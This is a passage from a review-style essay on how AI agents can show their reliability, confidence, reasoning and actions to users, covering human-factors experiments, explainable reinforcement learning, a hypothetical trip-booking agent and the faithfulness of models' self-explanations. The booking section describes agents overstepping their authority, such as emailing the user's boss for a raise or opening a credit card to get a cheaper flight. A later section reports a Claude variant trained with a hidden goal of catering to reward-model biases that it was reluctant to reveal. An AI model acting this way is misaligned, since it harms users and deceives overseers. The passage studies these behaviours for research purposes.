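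The reviews also covered different outcomes. Rajabiyazdi looked at task performance in the analysis of ten studies, while van de Merwe and colleagues also included situation awareness and workload. A display that helps people answer questions about an agent makes the results in their review more favorable, even if nobody makes a better decision with it. Performance can also mean speed or accuracy. If a display makes people slower and more accurate, it will look good or bad depending on which measure goes into the average. If it makes them accept more right advice and more wrong advice, the two effects may cancel out.

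The type of task may matter even more. Van de Merwe and colleagues found the most consistent gains in accuracy when people responded to an agent's proposals, and moderately positive results when they supervised an agent and could step in. The effects were unclear when people only watched. A review that included more experiments in which people only watched would probably find a smaller average benefit, even if the displays were the same.

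The review's selection rules also affected its result. A keyword search found 1,575 separate articles, from which the review kept only peer-reviewed experiments on safety-critical work published by January 2021. It excluded technical reports, and findings of no difference are more likely than exciting ones to stay in such reports. The cut-off date also excluded the experiments with navigators and Army aviators. Two earlier reviews had each covered only five experiments, two of which appeared in both, and found the evidence inconsistent or incomplete.

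An average may not be what a designer needs in any case. A warning about fog, a wheel of coloured wedges and a screen of start-up steps do different jobs, so their average effect doesn't describe any of them.

### Who took part, and what changed

Nine of the 17 studies had a military setting, mostly drones or support for ground troops. Twelve used students or members of the public. Only four used people experienced in the work, and in two of those, the participants were ordinary drivers. The samples ranged from 10 to 176 people.

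It is hard to tell from this research whether experts and novices benefit from the same information, because experience and task tend to vary together. The strongest gains come largely from people without relevant experience who choose between plans, and the most mixed results come from professionals who supervise running systems. Professionals may need the displays less because they can already tell what the plant or the traffic is doing, or supervision may be harder to support. Licensed nuclear crews did benefit from the component displays, so experience can't be the whole explanation.

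Every study in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues added information in cumulative steps, which is the most serious limit of this evidence. In Mercado's experiment, for example, nobody saw the uncertainty without also seeing the reasons. Participants might have needed both to reach the 81% rejection rate, or they might have done just as well with a single line about the fog.

These possibilities lead to different designs. If a warning about uncertainty works without the agent's reasons, the agent can leave them out and save the user some reading. If people need the reasons to use the warning, leaving them out would also remove the protection the warning gives. Researchers could test this by comparing four groups of users, who would see the plans alone, the plans with reasons, the plans with uncertainty, or all three.

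## Whether stated reliability and confidence help users

An agent can warn people that it may be wrong, without giving reasons, by displaying how often it is right, for example "93% correct". Experiments on such figures have had mixed results, even though a figure that takes a second to read ought to suit busy users.

Suppose a woman photographs mushrooms with an app that names them. The app could tell her about its mistakes in three ways:

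- *Overall reliability*: it names 93% of mushrooms correctly.
- *The reason for a past error*: it got yesterday's mushroom wrong because lamplight had turned the photo yellow.
- *Confidence in a single case*: there is a 60% chance that this mushroom is a chanterelle.

The overall reliability figure helps a user decide whether to use the app at all, but it is the same for every mushroom. Only the confidence figure is specific to the mushroom she is identifying. The reason for yesterday's error is useful if she can recognise and avoid the same conditions, for example by taking today's photo in daylight.

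A mushroom identification app's confidence is calibrated if it matches results, so that names given at 90% are right nine times in ten and names given at 60% are right six times in ten. A user can hardly check this herself, because even if 45 of 50 names given at 90% turn out to be right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. Calibration alone doesn't make the figure useful. If the app is right 93% of the time overall, displaying 93% for every mushroom would be perfectly calibrated but would add nothing to the overall figure.

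### Early support

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students at Cameron University used a program that looked for a target in pictures of woodland. Students who had seen the program make errors came to distrust it even when it was reliable, unless they had learned why it might err.

An explanation of why a program made mistakes increased users' trust and reliance even when neither was warranted, so Lyons is too generous in describing such explanations as helping people calibrate their trust. A user who hears that a program mistakes certain shadows for soldiers can be more careful in the evening, but she may also just find its errors easier to excuse.

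Lyons is more persuasive on overall reliability. He argues that information about a system's reliability helps people calibrate their trust when they are uncertain. His evidence is *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009), a paper on systems that help soldiers distinguish friends from enemies.

In *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008) tested 60 teams of one person and two agents each. According to Schwartz and colleagues, people who learned the agent's actual reliability trusted it more and performed better. When reliability was low, they became better at using its advice only where it suited the situation.

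The best-known evidence that it helps to show users an agent's confidence in each case comes from a study of pilots. Ice on an aircraft can cause a stall, and the right response depends on the kind of icing. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle icing. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the network was overall, while the other half saw its continually updated confidence.

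Among experienced pilots, those who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the network's accuracy more precisely.

In *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022) describe similar evidence from an experiment by Kunze and colleagues, in which a simulated heartbeat showed how certain an automated driving system was. Drivers with this display took over significantly faster before a collision than drivers without it. But Eloy and colleagues also cite the experiment as evidence that hard-to-interpret displays can add to people's workload.

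### Aids with a known success rate

Experiments with simpler tasks have been less favourable. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017), participants judged whether a square of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, which was hard because the split was only 52 to 48. A program helped them on some trials, and the instructions stated that it was right 93% of the time.

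Participants in the first experiment were right about 84% of the time on their own and about 90% of the time with the program. They would have reached 93% if they had accepted all of the program's answers, but they overruled it too often even though they knew its reliability.

The program also displayed the strength of its evidence, as in "Orange 2.14". Participants knew that a higher number meant the program was more likely to be right. In theory this number is very useful, because someone who weighed it properly against her own impression would have had a sensitivity (d′) about 1.06 higher than participants achieved.

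In the second experiment, a new group saw the colour but not the number. The program raised their d′ by 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the group that saw the number. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.27 to 0.41, so the number may have helped or hurt a little, but there is no sign that it helped much. A third group saw the number and also earned or lost five points for each answer, but their performance still fell far short of the ideal.

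The format might be to blame, because users could not tell from the screen what odds a given strength represented. Under the program's statistical model, a strength of x corresponds to odds of exp(3x) that its answer is right. A strength of 0.2 therefore means odds of about 1.8 to 1, or a 65% chance, while 2.14 means odds of more than 600 to 1.

Clearer formats didn't help much either. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, expressed the strength as a raw number, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. In a further experiment, they used words with or without a visual scale. Performance was similar in every format and well below the ideal.

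People don't necessarily make better use of a more reliable aid. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved people's judgments, but a 60% reliable aid did not. In *Leaving money on the table*, which tested 127 people in 2023, participants fell furthest short of the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They should have relied on the aid more in those conditions, but they did not.

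This is disuse, whereas most warnings about reliable agents concern misuse. A person who gives her full attention to one judgment at a time has more opportunity to overrule the machine than a developer approving her fiftieth request of the day.

Bartlett and McCarley also report that in earlier research, including the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people generally moved their cut-off in the right direction when an aid gave a verdict, but not far enough. Reliability information can therefore improve reliance and still leave people well short of the best use of the aid.

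### Reliability described in words

A manufacturer may prefer to call an agent "highly reliable" rather than publish a figure. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave participants descriptions like this in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. The 193 participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles on each of 120 missions, with advice from a program called the Recommender. It was 65% reliable for one group, whose instructions called it "only reasonably reliable", and 90% reliable for the other, whose instructions called it "highly reliable" but not perfect.

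Participants had to choose a vehicle and judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Accepting good advice counted as a hit only if they also judged the information correctly. Half of each group saw the Recommender's scores for each vehicle, and the other half also saw how it had calculated them.

With the plainer display, people had fewer hits when the Recommender was less reliable. The fuller display removed this difference, so it protected people against disuse, but it didn't protect them against misuse. People with the fuller display rejected 76% of wrong plans from the less reliable Recommender but only 65% from the more reliable one, about the same as with the plainer display (67%).

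Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people checked the calculations less carefully when the Recommender was usually right. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because the effect of reliability on rejections didn't differ significantly between the two displays. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the wording, because the actual reliability changed along with the description and participants learned after every mission whether the advice had been correct.

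### Confidence labels on 200 missions

Tatasciore and colleagues tested confidence and reasoning together in 2024. Their 131 participants, all students, did a version of the same task for course credit and up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance. For each mission, they compared two vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could discover them. The importance of these factors changed from mission to mission, as did hazards such as rain. The Recommender was right 75% of the time.

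Each student completed 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with a fuller one. The basic display showed how much weight the Recommender gave to each factor. The fuller display added the Recommender's reasoning, with a bar graph of how it had calculated each score and which hazards it had included.

For 67 of the students, each recommendation also had a label, either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". These students learned during training that highly confident recommendations were right 90% of the time and somewhat confident ones 60% of the time. Tatasciore and colleagues assigned the labels so that, in each set of 100 missions, 45 of the 50 highly confident recommendations and 30 of the 50 somewhat confident ones were right. The other 64 students saw no labels.

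| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no labels | 85% | 72% | 1.79 | −0.23 |
| Reasoning, no labels | 91% | 73% | 2.18 | −0.40 |
| Basic, with labels | 87% | 72% | 1.83 | −0.27 |
| Reasoning, with labels | 91% | 73% | 2.13 | −0.39 |

(One summary table in the paper appears to swap the hit rates for the two displays. The figures above come from its more detailed results.)

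Without labels, showing the reasoning raised the number of correct decisions from about 82 to about 87 in 100. It also made correct decisions faster and lowered the workload that students reported. But the whole gain in correct decisions came from students accepting more right advice. They rejected almost exactly as much wrong advice as before, and their bias (c) moved further towards agreeing.

This differs from Mercado's base-defence experiment, in which fuller displays helped people reject wrong advice. The supporting information in that experiment was always accurate, whereas the Recommender's mistakes were in its reasoning. If it had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, and the student had to compare the graph with the map to notice. The experiments differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that much of the protection against wrong advice depends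 on the agent's reasons being sound.

The labels had no significant overall effect on any measure, but students didn't ignore them. They accepted 91% of right advice when it was labeled highly confident and 87% when it was labeled somewhat confident. They rejected 64% of wrong advice labeled highly confident and 74% of wrong advice labeled somewhat confident. They also took longer over the somewhat confident advice, about 12.0 seconds for a correct decision compared with 10.3.

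The labels changed how ready students were to agree: the bias measure c fell from −0.23 to −0.53 when the label said "highly confident". They didn't make students significantly better at telling right advice from wrong. Students agreed more with confident advice and less with doubtful advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped that a label such as "somewhat confident" might prompt students to study the reasoning and find any mistake. They found no evidence of this, as the labels had much the same effect on students' accuracy whether or not the reasoning was on the screen.

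### Why accurate labels may not help

The simplest explanation is that even an accurate confidence label can lead a student to reject advice that is more often right than wrong. A student who accepts all the advice gets 75 of 100 missions right. If she rejects the advice on the 50 missions marked "somewhat confident", she gets 20 of those right and 45 of the others, for a total of 65.

This happens because even "somewhat confident" advice is right more often than not. If she knows nothing else about a mission, she should accept the advice under either label, so the label can't improve her decision.

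In McGuirl and Sarter's experiment, by contrast, the network's advice was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% of the time when it was low, according to Tatasciore and colleagues. Pilots could do better by automatically doing the opposite of low-confidence advice, and some reported that they always disagreed with it. The table compares the two sets of labels for a user who does no checking, assuming that there are two options and that half of the advice has each label.

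| What the user does | Labels right 90% and 60% of the time | Labels right 89% and 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 75 in 100 | 57 in 100 |
| Rejects all low-confidence advice | 65 in 100 | 82 in 100 |

So the success with pilots may be due more to that particular network than to any general benefit of confidence displays. An engineer who found that an aid's low-confidence advice was wrong three times in four could reverse that advice or have the aid withhold it. The pilots' strategy also hurts them when low-confidence advice is right, because they reject it anyway.

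Students in the newer experiment can examine the vehicles themselves as well as read the label. In 20 practice missions without the Recommender, they were right about 83% of the time, compared with the Recommender's 75%. A student this accurate can still use the label to judge how strong her doubts must be before she overrules the advice.

If both kinds of error do equal harm, the formula for the best cut-off gives a different value for each label:

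Somewhat confident: c = ln(0.40 ÷ 0.60) ÷ 1.87 = −0.22

Highly confident: c = ln(0.10 ÷ 0.90) ÷ 1.80 = −1.22

The students' actual figures were −0.23 and −0.53. They responded almost perfectly to the somewhat confident advice but were far too sceptical of the highly confident advice. On average, they got about 44 of the 50 missions with highly confident advice right, one fewer than if they had always accepted that advice.

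Students would have gained little from the labels even if they had used them perfectly. A student with a d′ of 1.98, about the average in this experiment, who put every cut-off in the best place would get about 87 missions right without labels and 89 with them. An improvement that small would be hard to detect with about 65 people in each group, so the experiment doesn't prove that the labels were worthless. But a designer shouldn't expect much from them in a task like this one.

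### When confidence should help

Labels have more to offer when the user can't check everything. Suppose an operator receives the same 100 recommendations but has other work to do. She accepts whatever she has no time to check. When she does check, she catches 80% of the wrong advice and never rejects right advice. (These figures are invented.)

| What she checks | Errors she catches | Right decisions |
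|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 75 |
| 50 recommendations at random | 10 | 85 |
| The 50 marked "somewhat confident" | 16 | 91 |
| All 100 | 20 | 95 |

With the labels, she makes six more right decisions if she has time for half of the recommendations, and no more if she has time for all of them. The students were close to the second case, because they had up to 25 seconds for each mission, took about 11 seconds to make a correct decision, and had nothing else to do.

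Tatasciore and colleagues make a similar suggestion, noting that Wiczorek and Manzey found a benefit from alarms with a middle level, such as "potentially too high", when people had a second task at the same time. The instructor pilots also had a second task, flying an aircraft. A direct test would have people do the mission task and a second task together, with and without labels.

Labels can also help when one error is worse than the other. If accepting wrong advice does twice as much harm as rejecting right advice, a user who can't check the advice should reject any that is less than 67% likely to be right. She should therefore accept the highly confident advice and reject the rest. If each wrongful rejection counts as one unit of harm, this does 40 units of harm over 100 missions, while accepting everything does 50.

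With mushrooms, one error is so much worse than the other that the label again makes no difference. If eating a poisonous mushroom is a thousand times worse than throwing away a good one, the woman with the app should not eat a mushroom even if the app gives a 99% chance that it is safe. She needs an expert to identify it.

Confidence is more useful if it separates right answers from wrong ones sharply. Suppose another Recommender is also right 75 times in 100. It marks 30 recommendations as doubtful, and 9 of those are right, as are 66 of the other 70. A user who rejects every doubtful recommendation gets 87 missions right without checking anything. If the screen gives the two groups' chances of being right as 30% and 94%, this Recommender is exactly as well calibrated as the original. It is more useful because its confidence ratings better separate right recommendations from wrong ones,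 and improving the wording or layout of the original's screen cannot make up for that difference.

However, a confidence figure, like any forecast, doesn't account for information the agent lacks. If the mushroom app was not trained on a poisonous local species that looks just like a chanterelle, it might identify that species as a chanterelle with 95% confidence, and a user who has learned to check only low-confidence identifications would not check it.

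## What systems that learn must add

Lyons's models and the SAT model suit machines whose behavior doesn't change over time. An engineer who designs an ordinary thermostat chooses the temperature at which the heating comes on and can print it in the manual. A learning thermostat derives that temperature from data, such as the times when people in the house have turned the dial. Its manufacturer can't print the temperature in advance, and it may change with the family's habits or after a software update.

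If a system learns from its user, she needs to know how to teach it. If it changes only when the developer replaces it, she needs to know when that happens and whether her experience with the old version still applies.

### Learning from the user

Fallon and Blaha, who dealt mainly with systems that improve with use, extended Lyons's models to cover what users must know about such systems. One of their examples is a program that recommends products and learns only from users' ratings. Suppose a customer buys from a shop for a year, returns half of what she buys, and never rates anything. The recommendations don't improve because she has given the program nothing to learn from, but she decides that it is useless.

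The table applies their additions to this shop. The figures are invented, except for the 80% ceiling, which Fallon and Blaha also use as an example.

| What the user should know | Lyons's model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| That the system learns | Intentional | The recommendations adapt to each customer |
| Which input it learns from | Intentional | Only ratings count, not purchases or returns |
| How fast and how evenly it will improve | Task | Expect little change during the first 20 ratings |
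| Its likely ceiling | Task | At best, about 80% of recommendations will suit her |
| Its record so far | Task | She liked 40 of the last 50 |

Fallon and Blaha connect the first item to the intentional model, and the learning rate and ceiling to the task model. The other two items could go elsewhere.

The first two items affect performance as well as trust, because the customer partly determines how good the program becomes. But teaching it takes effort, and Fallon and Blaha warn that users find it frustrating when a system keeps asking whether it was right, and may stop answering. A program could learn from purchases instead, which would take no effort from her, but then she might teach it something by accident. If she buys her nephew a drum kit, the program may recommend drumsticks for months unless she knows that it learns from purchases and can exclude this one.

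The learning rate matters most at the start. Some systems barely improve at first, and others overcorrect and make new mistakes before they get better, so a customer who expects steady progress may give up in the second week. The limit on the system's performance matters later. If she expects the system to become perfect, she may lose all trust in it after a few errors, even though it is performing as well as it ever will.

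Developers often can't predict either of these. How fast the program learns depends on how many products the customer rates and how consistent her taste is, and the developer doesn't know either in advance. Fallon and Blaha acknowledge this problem and suggest giving users easy access to the system's past results, including how quickly it learned in similar settings.

### What a record can show

A customer who liked 40 of the last 50 recommendations has an 80% success rate, but 50 is a small sample. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which true rates are plausible:

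(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²]) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.80), n is the number of results (50), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This gives an interval of about 67% to 89% for how often the program suits her, so the record can't show whether the program has reached a ceiling of 80%.

It is even harder to tell from such a record whether the program is learning. Suppose she liked 18 of the first 25 recommendations and 22 of the next 25. The program's success rate rose from 72% to 88%, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a decline of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 38, so the rise may be due to chance.

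A longer record gives a more precise estimate. With 800 successes in 1,000 recommendations, the interval narrows to between 77% and 82%. However, a program that learns changes between the first recommendation and the thousandth. If its success rate rose steadily from 70% to 90%, the 80% average is out of date, however precise it is. The last 50 results better reflect current performance, but the estimate they give is much less precise. A display could show both figures, with the interval beside the recent one so that the user doesn't rely on it too heavily.

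An update makes the problem worse. If the shop replaces the model behind the program, the old record may no longer apply. After three successes in three attempts with the new model, the interval for its success rate would run from 44% to 100%. The developer can help by testing both versions on the same stored cases before the update.

The totals from such a test can still mislead. If the old version got 40 of 50 cases right and the new one gets 42, the update may have fixed seven old errors and introduced five new ones. Someone who relied on the program for those five kinds of case is now worse off and needs to know which cases changed.

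### Explaining agents that act under uncertainty

A record shows how often a system succeeds, but not why it chose a particular action. Researchers have developed ways to explain such choices automatically in reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. The agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, may consist of millions of numbers in a neural network, which no user could interpret.

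Agents often have to act without observing everything that matters. Engineers describe such a problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions and their likely effects, the observations the agent might make and how likely each one is in each state, and the reward. The agent keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible state, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

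Wang, Pynadath and Hill wrote sentence templates that a program fills in from these parts (*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, 2016). Their simulated robot scans buildings in a foreign town for chemical weapons and gunmen, and a human teammate then decides whether to put on protective gear before going in.

| Part of the POMDP | What the robot can report |
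|---|---|
| Belief | It is 67% confident that the building is safe |
| Observation | Its chemical sensor has found traces of a dangerous substance |
| Reliability of observations | Its camera fails to detect gunmen 30% of the time |
| Likely outcome | The teammate has a 33% chance of injury without the gear |
| Expected reward | Going in without the gear is dangerous, but the gear will slow the teammate down a little |

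*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies this as one of four works that explain an action both by the information behind it and by its expected results. Users may need both. Suppose there is an even chance that gunmen are in a building, and the camera misses them 30% of the time but never reports gunmen who aren't there. If the camera detects nobody, the chance that gunmen are inside is

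(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.15 ÷ 0.65, or about 23%

Suppose a robot is 77% confident that a building is safe. Putting the gear on and taking it off again takes 40 seconds, while an injury causes a three-minute delay. The gear therefore saves time on average whenever the chance of danger is above 40 ÷ 180, or about 22%. Here the chance is 23%, so the robot should recommend the gear, though only narrowly. A teammate who learned only that the robot was 77% confident of safety would find that recommendation strange.

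Wang and colleagues tested some of these reports with people recruited online, and analysed the results from 202 of them. Each person completed three missions with one version of the robot. One version was always right, while another had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. The table gives the results for the faulty version.

| What the robot reported | Successful missions | Correct decisions | Trust in its ability (1–7) |
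|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 52.2% | 71.9% | 4.31 |
| Verdict and two sensor readings | 43.0% | 74.0% | 4.28 |
| Verdict and three sensor readings | 93.7% | 87.0% | 6.07 |
| Verdict and confidence | 97.0% | 91.9% | 6.15 |

The first two readings came from the chemical sensor and the camera, and the third came from a microphone that could pick up hostile conversations. The first two didn't help with gunmen, because a teammate who doubted the camera still didn't know whether anyone was inside. The confidence figure helped because it fell when the sensors disagreed, which sometimes happened when the verdict was wrong. Explanations made no significant difference with the robot that was always right.

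The gains are large, but the study has two weaknesses. Wang and colleagues ran it in two rounds and introduced the two helpful explanations only in the second, so they were comparing people from different rounds. They also excluded 18 people with incomplete data, all of whom had worked with robots that gave explanations, so the people who coped worst with the extra text may have dropped out.

In *Is It My Looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018) avoided the first weakness by having each of 61 students at a US military school work with every version of a robot that was right 80% of the time. When the robot stated its confidence, students followed its advice less often (78.9% of the time instead of 89.3%) and made more correct decisions (85.1% instead of 69%). These averages imply that, with the confidence figure, students followed only about a third of the wrong advice instead of nearly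 all of it, and slightly more of the right advice.

This result is much better than what Tatasciore and colleagues found for confidence labels. One likely reason is that their participants could compare the vehicles themselves, while these students had little other information before entering a building.

But the confidence figure didn't help students understand the robot. When asked which part needed repair, they scored an average of 0.41 out of 1 without the figure and 0.28 with it, even though they felt they understood the robot better with it. Confidence may be enough for a user who only has to decide about the next building, but one who has to repair or teach the robot needs to know which sensor failed.

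Wang and colleagues' templates also depend on a model with parts that people can name, such as "camera" and "gunmen". The researchers supplied that model, and the robot didn't learn during the missions. An agent that learns its own model may have no such labels.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) devised a way to explain the actions of agents of this kind. Their agent learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. They added a second network that works backwards from the action the user wanted and produces a picture of the surroundings in which the agent would have chosen it. In their example, a robot doesn't handle a pallet as expected because of the pallet's colour. The user can't retrain the robot, but she can change the pallet once she sees from the picture how it would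 need to differ.

In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, 70 people watched an agent fail to make coffee in four simulated scenarios and tried to identify what had gone wrong. A random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. People who saw the pictures understood the failures significantly better. However, the researchers had deliberately trained the agent in surroundings that never changed, so that a single moved, blocked or missing object would disrupt it. A robot trained in thousands of kitchens might fail for several reasons at once, which would be harder to show in a picture.

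Explanations can also include features that the agent's behaviour depends on only some of the time. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), users predicted a simulated rescue team's behaviour better when explanations included these uncertain features as well as certain ones, and took no longer to answer. Results like these are hard to compare because researchers tend to build their own test environments. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that systematic tests of explanations on established benchmarks for human-agent teams are still limited.

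### Booking a trip with a language-model agent

A language-model agent has a wider range of actions than a rescue robot, and may send emails, run programs and spend money during one task. Bansal and colleagues list five things such an agent needs to communicate: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, whether it has caused side effects, and whether it has achieved the goal. *ADEPTS*, a design framework from Meta (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), similarly recommends that agents show their inputs, reasoning, plans and past actions, and track their progress.

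Suppose a woman asks an agent to book a trip to Lisbon for no more than 900 euros, in time for a meeting at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. Before the agent starts, she needs to know whether it can use her calendar, email and credit card, and whether she can interrupt it safely.

A general statement such as "can search the web" may mislead her. When Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT to chart a public dataset about leaves, it charted simulated data instead. ChatGPT could browse the web, but the tool it used to run programs had no internet connection. A booking agent with the same limitation might find real fares in its browser and then compare made-up ones in a program. The woman could notice this if the agent showed where and when it had found each price.

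Next, the user needs to see the agent's plan. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, an agent mistakes a business trip for a holiday and books scenic flights and a resort far from the meeting. If the plan had begun "Purpose: holiday", the user could have corrected it before the agent spent anything. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an agent ask permission for costly or irreversible actions and perhaps go ahead with others without asking. This agent could search freely but would stop before buying a non-refundable ticket.

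While working, the agent may act too quickly for her to follow. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that emails hotels to negotiate prices and then emails the user's boss to ask for a raise, because a bigger budget would allow a better trip. Displaying the current step would help little if the agent sent the email a fraction of a second later. The agent should have to stop before it sends such a message. It should also alert her if the plan runs into trouble, for example if the only flight within her budget lands on Tuesday at eleven.

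D'Oro and colleagues distinguish three judgments an agent might make about its own success, and compare each to a quantity in reinforcement learning. The agent can judge whether a finished task succeeded (a reward function), whether an unfinished one is likely to succeed (a value function), and whether a proposed action is promising (an action-value function). In the Lisbon example, the agent would judge whether the user has a suitable booking, whether it can still find one for 900 euros, and whether it should take the last cheap seat now. The user can't learn any of this from a message that the task is "80% complete".

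After the agent books the trip, the user needs evidence that it achieved her goal. A successful payment doesn't show that she will arrive before nine or that the hotel is near the meeting. She can check both quickly if the agent's summary links to the airline's and hotel's confirmations, which also let her catch any errors in the summary.

She also needs to know what else has changed. Bansal and colleagues describe an agent that signs its user up for a credit card to get a cheaper flight. The agent might also have reserved two spare hotel rooms or given her passport number to a travel site. A report that covered only the flight and the hotel would omit all of this.

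If the agent has mistaken this trip for a holiday, it may store the note "prefers resorts" and choose badly again for the next trip in June. Bansal and colleagues recommend making such inferred preferences visible, and describe how ChatGPT lets users see and delete facts it has stored about them. They also point out that an agent's abilities may change over time, so it may have to describe them to users more than once.

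Lyons's task model already included plans, progress and success. The most important additions here are access, side effects and memory, because these agents, unlike a rescue robot, can open a credit card account or misremember a user's hotel preferences. The argument for disclosing them is based on examples rather than experiments. Bansal and colleagues drew on earlier research and their experience of building agents, and D'Oro and colleagues proposed their framework without testing it on users.

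### When the agent doesn't learn from its user

Fallon and Blaha's list is less useful for many language-model agents, because the underlying model stays the same between the developer's updates, whatever a user tells it. Suppose the woman writes, "Never book me a flight before seven in the morning". The agent may follow this rule only until the conversation ends, or it may store the rule and use it on later trips. The developer might also use the conversation to train a model released months later, which may or may not follow the rule.

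A notice that the agent "learns from your feedback" could describe any of these, but only a stored rule would do what she probably expects. It would be more useful to tell her what will happen to this particular correction. If the agent says "I will follow this for the current trip only," she knows she has to repeat the rule next time.

A promise to learn may not achieve much. In a 2018 experiment by Wang and colleagues, some versions of a robot admitted each mistake and promised to update their algorithms after the mission. This had no significant overall effect on students' trust, understanding or decisions. When the robot didn't state its confidence, the promise seemed to raise trust slightly, from 2.86 to 3.13 out of 7, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.054). Each student worked with each version for only one mission and never saw it improve, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond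 to a robot that keeps its promise.

The learning rate and the ceiling also mean less for an agent that stores rules. A rule against early flights is either in its memory or not, so the agent doesn't gradually get better at avoiding them, as a recommender might get better at predicting taste. The agent may still not apply a stored rule every time, because a language model's output varies. Bansal and colleagues describe an agent that is given the same theorem twice and checks its proof only the second time. One trip without an early flight is therefore weak evidence that the agent will always apply the rule.

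Users of an agent like this would probably get more value from being told about an update than from a forecast of its learning. A useful notice would say when the model changed, what the agent has gained or lost access to, whether it kept the user's stored rules, and how the new model compared with the old one on the same test bookings. The woman could then watch the next booking closely, even if the agent had handled the last twenty without a mistake.

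## Whether a learned agent's account of itself is true

A booking agent might tell its user that it was looking for the cheapest flight, that it chose this one because it lands before nine, and that it checked every airline. All the views above assume such statements are accurate. But a language model learns both to act and to describe its actions, and it can learn to do one well without the other.

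Outsiders can check an agent's claims about its results more easily than its claims about its goals and reasons. For example, a user can check an airline's records to see whether an agent booked a flight, but there is no record of why the agent preferred that flight.

### Describing a process without inspecting it

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of a fluent explanation that doesn't match the process behind it. Researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one that estimates the answer and one that works out the last digit exactly. But when someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the method taught in school, which involves carrying the 1.

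Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic by getting the answers right. The model describes the school method, which is a valid way to add but not the one it uses, so a user who wanted to know when its sums might go wrong would be studying the wrong method.

The same problem can affect what an agent says about its goals. In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of catering to the biases of the models that scored its answers. Claude was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked directly, but the researchers found signs of it in the model's internal activity. Inspecting a model this way is not yet a practical alternative to asking it, because Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and a person needs a few hours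 to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

Philosophers call the special way people know their own mental states "privileged access." To test whether a model has anything similar, researchers can compare its account of itself with the guess of an outsider who has the same evidence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a case in which the model does no better than the outsider at reporting its temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Whatever the real setting, the model generally reports a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence. A second model that reads the same prompt and sentence can infer the temperature just as accurately, so the first model seems to be judging its own writing as any reader would.

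*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results from other tests. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's judgements matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

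*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can describe some of their internal states accurately, but not consistently. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) is more sceptical. In some earlier tests, models could often infer the right answer from the wording of the input alone, and their performance fell almost to chance without that clue. In others, researchers altered a model's internal activity to see whether the model could detect the change. *Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that the models detected only that something was unusual, not that anyone had changed their internal state.

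Even the more optimistic finding is of limited use to someone booking a flight. If a model's account of its reasons is sometimes accurate but she can't tell when, she still has to check it.

### Hints planted in exam questions

Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks more promising than asking for an explanation afterwards, because the model uses the text to work on the problem. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether such reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it with other models.

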